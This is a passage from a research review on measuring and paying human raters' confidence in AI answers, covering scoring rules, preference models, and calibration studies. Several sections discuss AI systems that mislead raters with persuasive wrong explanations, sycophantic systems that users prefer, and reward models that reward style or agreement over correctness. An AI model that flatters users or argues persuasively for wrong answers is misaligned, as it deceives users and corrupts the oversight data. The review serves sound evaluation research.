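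Risk aversion in the usual sense doesn't seem to cause the false reports. In theory, attitudes to risk should affect reports under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule. Participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict false reports under either. In a similar comparison using the quadratic rule, people also made more false reports when they had full information (39.2% compared with 25.6%, for chances other than 50%). So the standard argument for preferring the binarized rule may address a problem that few people have.

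Raters of AI answers have to form their own credences, so the later reports in this experiment are closer to their situation. In these reports too, people with exact information were more likely to answer 50% when the evidence pointed elsewhere. When the right answer was moderately far from 50%, they answered 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without the information.

This distortion can hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of men's and women's confidence about winning a small tournament. When participants knew only that honesty was best, men rated their chances of winning 15 points higher than similarly performing women. When participants had exact information about the payments, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. Similarly, a study could miss a difference between two AI systems if its payments pulled raters'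 reports toward 50%.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debate study also had detailed information about their incentives, since their screen showed the score they would receive if each answer were correct. If this display pulled judges toward 50%, we would expect them to be underconfident. At credences below 90%, judges in human debates were underconfident, but judges in human consultancies were overconfident, so it is unclear whether the display had this effect.

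Other researchers have confirmed Danz and colleagues' analysis but have not yet repeated the experiment successfully. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and found the same pull toward 50%. This makes a statistical error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether people elsewhere behave like students in Pittsburgh. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new experiment in which 140 participants would estimate chances in the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part, too few to be informative.

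### Online comparisons

Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule, BDM and a flat fee among 470 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The flat fee was 20 cents for each part of the study, and the other two methods offered a 40-cent prize in each part. Participants reported known chances, such as the chance of a particular die roll, and then how likely four factual statements were to be true, which is similar to rating an AI system's answers. Burdea and Woon explained the draws in words and gave little numerical detail, to avoid the problem Danz and colleagues had found.

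| | Flat fee | Binarized rule | BDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the payment answered correctly at first try | 72% | 73% | 47% |
| Perceived difficulty of the instructions, from 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 3.60 |

The first row is only a rough comparison because the questions had to differ between methods, but participants also found BDM harder. When the chances were known, average accuracy didn't differ between the three methods, but less-educated participants were more accurate with either incentive method than with the flat fee. Participants also reported exactly 50% for the factual statements less often with both incentive methods, and least often with the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that incentives made people think about the question instead of choosing the middle of the scale. If so, incentives would also reduce the use of 50% to mean "no idea".

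Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, reached a more negative conclusion about the same three approaches. Participants reported known chances less accurately under both the binarized rule and BDM than when simply asked, and the binarized rule reduced accuracy more. Both methods also took more time and effort. People who were better at reasoning about probability made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule.

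These results don't quite contradict the earlier ones, because the earlier benefit appeared mostly in statements of fact and among less-educated people. But neither comparison gives reason to expect complicated payments to make the average online rater more accurate about simple probabilities. Misunderstanding may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. In Burdea and Woon's sample, a third of participants failed at least one of five questions about what the numbers on the probability scale meant, even after a second try.

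### Whether to pay for accuracy

The best argument for paying raters for accuracy is that judging an AI system's answer takes work. A rater who could earn more by finding a bug in a program has a reason to look for it. Experiments with induced probabilities reveal little about this main benefit, because reporting the chance of drawing a red urn takes almost no work when the experimenter has just stated it. These experiments mostly test whether payments distort honest reports. Payments can also counteract other motives, such as wanting to please the company that made the AI system.

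Earlier evidence on paying people for their stated beliefs is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite studies in which paying worked better than not paying, and proper scoring rules worked better than improper ones. Burdea and Woon interpret the laboratory evidence as showing that paid beliefs predict people's own later choices better than unpaid ones but are no more accurate.

More effort from raters is better for training the system on reliable judgments, but it can bias a study of how far the system shifts users' credences. A well-paid rater who checks every line of a solution may see through an explanation that would mislead an ordinary user, so raters in such a study should have about as much reason to be careful as users do.

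If a researcher pays for accuracy, Danz and colleagues' results suggest truthfully telling raters that honest reports are best and briefly describing the procedure in words. Raters can ask for the exact numbers, but only one of 60 participants did so in the version without exact information. This approach produced far fewer false reports than giving full information, although it relies on trust, which the payment method was designed to make unnecessary.

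### Settling the bet when nobody knows the answer

All the payments so far require someone to find out whether the answer was correct. This is easy for an urn or a grade-school math problem. But developers often use raters because they have no cheaper way to judge an answer, and for some questions even experts disagree. Michael and colleagues scored their judges against the answer that each question's writer had marked as correct. Debaters' feedback suggested that some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked, and that a perfect judge would match the writer only about 92.5% of the time. The judges were therefore reporting how likely they thought it was that the writer had marked an answer as correct, which may be lower than their credence that it was correct.

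One solution is to check only some of the answers. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule remains proper if a report has only some chance of being scored, because this multiplies the expected score by a constant. A developer could ask experts to check a random 5% of answers and pay raters only for those. The choice of answers to check must not depend on what raters reported. If experts checked only the answers that raters doubted, a rater could avoid being scored by reporting high confidence.

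Settling fewer answers shrinks the incentive in proportion. With an $8 prize under the binarized rule, a rater who believes 80% but reports 70% loses 8 cents in expectation when every answer is settled, but only 0.4 cents when 5% are. A $160 prize would restore the incentive without changing the average cost. Alternatively, the developer can mix in questions whose answers it already knows and pay only for those. This works if raters can't tell which questions these are and judge them the same way as the others. It is least convincing for the hardest questions, for which known answers are also hardest to find.

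Experts make mistakes too. Suppose an expert approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. A rater with a credence of 0.8 should then expect the expert to approve with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. A rater with a credence of 0.5 should expect 0.55. If raters report whatever maximizes their expected score against the expert's verdict, a 30-point shift in their credence will appear as a 21-point shift in their reports.

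If the researcher knows how often the expert errs in each direction, they can correct the payments. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this method, called surrogate scoring, for forecasts about whether research findings will hold up, where the truth arrives a year later or never. Let S₁ be the score a report should earn if the answer is correct, and S₀ the score if it is incorrect. Let a be the expert's chance of rejecting a correct answer, and b the chance of approving an incorrect one. The rater then gets

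[(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b) if the expert approves,

[(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b) if the expert rejects.

With the expert above, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. A report of 80% should earn 0.96 if the answer is correct and 0.36 if it is not. The corrected payments are 1.046 if the expert approves the answer and 0.189 if the expert rejects it. The rater then gets 0.9 × 1.046 + 0.1 × 0.189 = 0.96 on average if the answer is correct, and 0.2 × 1.046 + 0.8 × 0.189 = 0.36 if it is incorrect. The rater therefore still does best by honestly reporting how likely the answer is to be correct.

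Misleading answers are the hardest case for this correction. The expert's 20% error rate is an average, and an explanation that fools raters may fool experts more often. If the expert approves 60% of a system's most persuasive wrong answers, raters who predict this will earn more by overstating their confidence in those answers. The expert therefore needs a way to judge answers that doesn't depend on their explanations, such as solving the problem without seeing them.

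### Paying raters for agreement

The cheapest alternative is to pay raters for agreeing with each other, without using an expert. Lehmann gives the example of a person who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but does better by labeling it "lynx" because they expect others not to recognize the species. The effect is worse for raters of AI answers. Suppose a rater notices an error in a solution and has a credence of 5% that the answer is correct, but expects the other raters to miss the error and report 80% on average. If the quadratic rule compares the rater's report with that average, they maximize their expected payment by reporting 80%, as if they had missed the error too.

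Rewarding agreement works better when raters have to agree with good judges. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts. Participants who had to predict the forecasts of a group with an excellent record were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and not significantly less accurate than those scored against the real outcomes. However, the expert group was scored against the real outcomes, so this method is closer to having an expert settle a bet than to rewarding agreement among ordinary raters.

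More elaborate methods, called peer prediction, try to make honesty the best strategy as long as everyone else is honest. But raters can earn as much or more if they all give the same report. In the first experimental test, which Lehmann also reviews, Mechanical Turk workers played a simple version repeatedly and soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports. Workers paid a fixed amount were more truthful. This version was unusually easy to exploit, and honesty required no effort, so the results may overstate the problem for raters who judge many different answers and can't see what others are doing.

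The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks raters to predict what others will say, and rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. Suppose 20 of 100 raters notice an error and say "incorrect", expecting 20% of raters to agree with them. The other 80 say "correct" and expect only 5% to disagree. On average, raters predicted that 8% would say "incorrect", but 20% did, so the raters who noticed the error earn a bonus even though they are in the minority.

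Researchers have rarely tested this mechanism itself. In most studies, they just tell people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the mechanism. In one of the experiments Lehmann describes, people who would really have to pay gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that truthful answers would earn more, said 47%. Telling people this seems to work, but it is strictly true only if other people are honest too. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. The truth serum also accepts only categorical answers such as "correct" or "incorrect", so it doesn't elicit raters' credences even if it makes them honest.

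## Preferences between two answers

To collect training data for RLHF, developers usually show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. This takes one click and requires no confidence scale or payment formula. The choice depends partly on how likely the rater thinks each answer is to be correct, but even under generous assumptions it can't be used to infer how high either credence is.

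### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers need a way to turn many choices into a score for each answer, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

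If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. In RLHF, the scores come from the reward model, a separate model that developers fit to raters' judgments.

The formula contains only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so raters' choices can't determine the overall level. Researchers have to set it by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

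The model also assumes that raters choose somewhat at random. If every rater had credences of 0.51 in A and 0.50 in B and always picked the answer they thought more likely to be correct, A would win every time, just as it would with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes a similar objection about the importance of improvements. Correcting an obvious spelling error and removing dangerous medical advice would each lead nearly everyone to prefer the new answer, so the model treats the two improvements as equal. Real datasets also tend to contain only one choice per pair of answers, which isn't enough to estimate how often raters would choose each.

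### The missing zero point

Suppose, generously, that an answer's score is the log odds of the rater's credence that it is correct. The chance of choosing A is then A's odds divided by the sum of A's and B's odds. Very different credences can lead to the same preference:

| Credence in A | Credence in B | Odds of A | Odds of B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
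| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1/3 | 2/11 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 69% |

In the first row the rater believes both answers, and in the last row neither. Preferences therefore do not determine a zero point, the score at which the rater thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, whose scores are not probabilities of being correct unless the developer calibrates them separately.

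The first row is possible only if both answers can be right, as with two programs that solve the same problem. If exactly one of the two must be right, the credences add up to 1 and only the middle row fits. The preference then identifies the credences, as long as the generous assumption holds. It no longer identifies them when there are three or more possible answers.

A researcher can't use preferences between two answers to detect a change that raises raters' log odds for every answer equally. Suppose raters come to trust AI systems more, which adds 1.39 to their log odds that any given answer is correct. Their credence in one wrong answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and in another from 0.2 to 0.5. Both credences are now 30 points further from the truth, but raters choose the first answer 80% of the time before and after the change. If the change came from a new version of the model, a researcher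 could detect it by comparing the new version's answers with the old version's, but not by comparing the new version's answers with each other.

### Style and length

Raters also reward qualities other than correctness. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

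log odds of choosing A = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models that wrote the answers, Δ_f is the difference between the answers in a feature f, such as length, measured in standard deviations, and γ_f is that feature's weight.

When the statistical model included only formatting features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning. Adding length and language features reduced this to 11.0%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all of them moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the associations may not be causal, since a longer answer may also be more complete. The adjusted ranking didn't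 clearly match outside tests of ability better than the original ranking did.

Raters prefer longer answers more strongly in some settings than in others. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on three more general sites. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates the effect of length on the win rate at 21.4% and finds no significant effect for a measure of differences in content.

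Citations have similarly mixed effects. In *Search Arena* (2025), citations that didn't support the claim next to them raised an answer's score almost as much as citations that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But SciArena's voters preferred correctly attributed citations, and the voters in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

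An irrelevant citation could make a rater prefer an answer in two ways. It could raise the rater's credence in a wrong answer, and the preference would then reflect the shift that a researcher wants to measure. Or the rater could think both answers equally likely to be right and like the one that looks better researched. A study must ask raters about correctness as well as preference to distinguish these cases.

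Tone seems to affect credence directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers and more careful expert annotators looked for errors in a model's answers. When instructions made the model less assertive, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in its normal answers, but the experts found fewer. The crowdworkers apparently took a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

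Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose between two answers to a medical question and also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians rated their chosen answer less accurate than the other in 2.1% of cases and equally accurate in 37%. When the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the answer they had rated more accurate about 97% of the time. When the ratings were equal, a clinician may have noticed a difference in accuracy too small for a five-point scale, or may have preferred the clearer answer.

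Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different ratings predicted the choice, using a measure on which 0 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. All the features together scored 0.731, about 0.18 more than the first group alone and 0.14 more than the second, so most of what the two groups predict must overlap. Surface qualities therefore matter, but this doesn't show that clinicians ignore accuracy. The same clinicians gave the ratings and the preferences, so they may also have adjusted one to fit the other.

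The most preferred model failed on accuracy in 18.4% of ratings, compared with 3.3% for the third most preferred. The models didn't all answer the same questions, which may explain part of that gap.

### Agreement with the user

People might also prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

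| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually correct, so we would expect the second row from raters who care about accuracy. The last row is more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena, whose voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Since the three groups also saw different conversations, it's hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to the raters rather than the conversations.

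People's preferences about which AI system to talk to can also differ from their judgments of quality. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another system to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward model trained on such choices would give the sycophantic system a high score, even though the people who chose it didn't find its advice especially useful.

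Bradley–Terry scores alone can't reveal this kind of bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such scores can exactly represent raters' choices if the log odds of the choices add up to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A consistent taste for familiar formats or concise answers meets this condition, so the model can fit the data perfectly while its scores measure taste as well as credence.

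### Seeing the other answer

Most people who use an AI system see one answer, but a rater who compares answers sees two. If the answers conflict, each is evidence against the other. Suppose exactly one of A and B is correct, and the rater starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The rater judges A's explanation to be four times as likely if A is correct as if it is not, and B's explanation to be twice as likely if B is correct as if it is not. Reading only A's explanation would raise the credence in A to 0.8, and reading only B's would raise the credence in B to 0.67. A rater who has read both can't hold both of these credences, because they add up to more than 1. If the explanations are independent pieces of evidence, the odds of A against B are 4 to 2, so the rater's credence should be 0.67 in A and 0.33 in B.

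If A is the wrong answer, its explanation shifts the rater's credence by 30 points when the rater reads it alone, but by only 17 when the rater also reads B's. Reading both also exaggerates the difference between the explanations. The log odds of A and B differ by 0.69 when different raters each read one explanation and by 1.39 when the same rater reads both.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a large effect of this kind. Participants judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true, with no explanation, one explanation by ChatGPT, or two that argued for opposite verdicts. Other participants were given search results.

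| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 14 points when participants read it alone, but not when they also read the opposing explanation. When the single explanation was right, however, participants were less accurate if they also read the opposing one. Each condition had only 16 participants, and they gave verdicts rather than preferences. Still, the results suggest that raters who compare conflicting answers will often be harder to mislead than users who see only one.

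*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that a fluent explanation for one answer can keep people from thinking of alternatives, while an explanation that names alternatives prompts them to look for evidence that would tell the answers apart.

Raters don't always adjust their credences as Bayes' rule requires. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents rated mutually exclusive diagnoses together but gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), showing people several AI responses had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they found the system, although some checked the responses against each other. That study asked about the system in general, so credence in a particular answer may still have changed.

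### Ranking credences

If raters judge only correctness, their choice between two models' answers to the same question shows which answer they give the higher credence. When both answers are wrong, the one raters choose more often is the one they find more believable. Researchers can make raters more likely to judge only correctness by asking "Which answer is more likely to be correct?" instead of "Which do you prefer?"

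Even when people are asked only the general question of which answer is better, their choices reflect correctness to some extent. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and marked 39 as equally good. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%), they chose the answer that a language model had scored as more correct.

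The answer that raters think is more likely to be correct may not be the one whose explanation raised their credence more. Suppose raters have a credence of 0.7 in one wrong answer before and after reading its explanation, while the explanation for another wrong answer raises their credence in that answer from 0.3 to 0.6. They will tend to choose the first answer, although only the second explanation misled them.

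Researchers can avoid this by asking raters which of two explanations for the same wrong answer argues for it better. The rater's prior credence in the answer is the same for both, so the preferred explanation should be the one that leaves the rater with the higher credence in it. This method would suit comparisons of a model before and after training, as with the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. But it wouldn't show whether either explanation raised the rater's credence, since the weaker one might lower it.

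### Strength of preference

Raters can also report how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The study was small and its task was about personalized answers, but the results suggest that stated strength helps identify which preferences are reliable.

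Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Asking this made each comparison only about 6% to 10% slower. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for comparisons outside the training data with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer people chose. The test favored the first model, which had trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. The payments were hypothetical, and the amounts may reflect style as well as correctness.

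Neither method restores the zero point, because both measure only a difference. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that preference strength determines scores only up to a constant, unless the researcher fixes the score of a reference item.

### "Both wrong" and reference items

One way to add a reference is to let raters reject both answers. Without this option, a developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score may get only the least bad of them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that failures of this kind more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They propose giving the rejection option a score of 0, so that the score of answer A is

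R_A = ln(share of raters who choose A / share who reject both)

If 60% choose A, 15% choose B and 25% reject both, A scores 0.88 and B scores −0.51. A score of 0 marks the threshold at which raters find an answer acceptable, which need not be a credence of 0.5. If scores are log odds, A's score implies a credence of 0.71 when the threshold is 0.5, and a credence of 0.88 when it is 0.75. Rho and Lee expect the threshold to vary with the question, and to be higher for factual questions than for creative ones. A "both wrong" option therefore has the same problem as an accept-or-reject verdict, because raters' credences can't be inferred from either without knowing their threshold.

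A comparison can also let raters answer "equally good" or "can't decide." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue from a formal model that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. But a tie doesn't show whether the rater believes both answers or neither.

A reference item of known probability would fix the zero point properly. The researcher could ask, "Which is more likely: that this answer is correct, or that a ball drawn at random from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100 is red?" The odds of drawing a red ball are 7/3. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and raters pick the answer 63% of the time, their odds that it is correct are about 4 (7/3 × 63/37), a credence of about 0.8. If they also prefer this answer to another one 69% of the time, their credence in the other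 is about 0.64.

Each question would need at least one comparison with the urn, because raters don't normally compare answers to different questions. The method also assumes that raters are as random in choosing between an answer and an urn as in choosing between two answers. Raters who always pick the more likely option would reveal only whether their credence is above or below 0.7. Varying the number of red balls would solve this, but the procedure would then be nearly the same as offering bets at random odds, and the researcher could skip the comparisons between answers.

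### Comparisons and single-answer ratings

Comparisons depend less than ratings on how raters use a scale, which is the best argument for them. Two raters who both have a credence of 0.9 that answer A is correct and 0.8 that answer B is correct may give very different ratings, but both will tend to choose A. Differences in their acceptance thresholds don't affect the choice either.

Raters also seem to agree with each other more when they compare two items than when they rate each one separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of images both ways, with five judgments per item. At least four of the five agreed in 65.6% of direct comparisons, but in only 52.7% when the researchers inferred preferences from ratings of single images. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. *Pairwise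 Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) also cites simplicity and higher agreement as reasons to use comparisons. However, higher agreement doesn't show that raters are more accurate, because they would also agree if they all liked bold text.

Comparisons aren't always quicker or cheaper than ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants judging videos of gestures finished comparison pages about six seconds faster than rating pages. But *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better at separating items of similar quality, so it combines the two. For long AI answers, reading a second answer may take much longer than choosing a number.

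The two methods can also give conflicting results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and separately choose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since different people's choices agreed only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for some ties. But they also found cases where people rated the more detailed answer higher, yet chose the more accurate one when comparing. In such cases, the comparison is closer to what a researcher interested in credence wants.

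Experiments with AI judges suggest the opposite. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had language models compare answers designed to be equal in quality. The models rarely declared a tie and often favored answers with distracting features, but when they rated the answers separately, they often gave identical scores. Human raters may behave differently, but anyone who must choose between two equally believable answers has to decide on some other basis, such as style. Allowing ties would remove some of these choices from the data.

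## Mistaken beliefs and distorted reports

When raters report 90% for each answer in a set and only 55% of the answers are correct, the raters are badly calibrated, but we can't tell why from these figures alone. They may have believed that each answer was 90% likely to be correct. If the AI system's explanations gave them that belief, a measure of misleading answers should detect this effect. Or they may have believed that each answer was 70% likely to be correct but written 90%, because they dislike sounding unsure or use 90% loosely to mean "probably". In that case, 20 points of the 35-point error come from how they used the scale, and a researcher should not blame the explanations for those 20 points.

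A calibration check compares raters' reports with the truth but doesn't measure their credences, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a distorted report. Suppose three raters each start with a credence of 50% and report 90% after reading the explanations.

| | Credence after reading | Report | Share of answers correct | Error in belief | Error in report | Real shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
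| Rater A | 0.90 | 90% | 55% | 35 points | 0 | 40 points |
| Rater B | 0.70 | 90% | 55% | 15 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rater C | 0.55 | 90% | 55% | 0 | 35 points | 5 points |

More data would measure the 35-point gap between reports and accuracy more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from mistaken beliefs and how much from distorted reports. The two errors can also cancel. If a rater is 90% confident in answers that are correct 70% of the time, but cautiously reports 70%, the rater looks perfectly calibrated.

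Economists have the same problem when they study political beliefs. If two groups report very different beliefs about a fact, they may actually disagree or they may be exaggerating. *Identification of misreported beliefs* argues that the difference matters because only actual polarization is likely to trigger extreme political reactions. Motivated beliefs, which are biased toward what a person would prefer to be true, are hard to identify for a similar reason. Researchers usually find them where people have a stake in the outcome, but *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that in these settings payments also give people a reason to misreport. For example, an employee of an AI developer may hope that the company's AI answers correctly. If a prize were worth twice as much to that person when the answer is correct, the binarized scoring rule would reward them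 for reporting 82% when their credence is 70%.

### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, and few had expert knowledge of the questions. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered trivia questions.

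Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants earned a flat fee and never saw the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

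Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, as Michael and colleagues did for debate judges. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

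| | Calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| GPT-3.5: people's confidence | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2: model's own confidence | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| PaLM 2: people's confidence | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini: model's own confidence | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o-mini: people's confidence | 0.165 | 0.593 |

These figures are for the models' ordinary explanations, which 122 of the participants read. People were much worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions they were also much worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference in calibration was small.

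Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included more questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but 63% of those in the study. A participant who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have been right about the model's accuracy in general but 22 points overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which had the largest calibration error, because PaLM 2 was right about half the time on both the full set of questions and the selected ones.

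The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in tone and length. Each described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was either long, short, or a bare statement with a median of nine words. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. They were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after bare statements. But the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

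Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the tone always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings for which it did, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was unsure. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error fell to 0.150 and the AUC rose to 0.694. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations.

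Even if models communicated their confidence perfectly, raters would still be left with many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and puts the average AUC at about 0.71. At that AUC, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold about half of its correct answers to lower its error rate to 5%.

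### Which results concern beliefs

The calibration errors in the study could reflect either mistaken beliefs or distorted reports, but the AUC is more informative because it depends only on the order of a person's ratings. Adding 10 points to every credence, or squeezing them all into the range from 70% to 95%, doesn't change a participant's AUC. Steyvers and colleagues calculated it separately for each participant, so differences between people's scales don't matter either. A consistent reporting habit therefore can't explain an AUC of 0.59. Careless clicking and coarse rounding could lower it somewhat, but most of the problem must be that participants didn't know which answers were wrong.

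Reporting habits also can't easily explain the effect of length. Some participants saw a question with a long explanation, and others saw the same question with a short one. Inflating everyone's ratings in the same way would change the size of a difference between the groups but could not create one. Long explanations must therefore have raised people's credences, unless they changed how people used the scale, which seems less likely.

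The participants' own choices are less useful for separating mistaken beliefs from distorted reports. On the multiple-choice questions they agreed with the model 82% of the time, but this doesn't show how strongly they believed its answers. With four options, someone with a credence of 0.4 in the model's answer could have the same reason to choose it as someone with a credence of 0.9.

Length is one of several surface features that can mislead people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested which of 57 features of AI explanations in a quiz game predicted that an answer was correct, and which predicted that people chose it. A language model graded how well each explanation reflected an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, and these grades were good predictors of correctness. People's choices depended more on quotations and on overlap with the question's wording.

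### Studies of newer models

GPT-3.5 made errors that later models would not make, so people might now have better reasons for their confidence. But a later model can also argue better for a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and has since withdrawn. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the model, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

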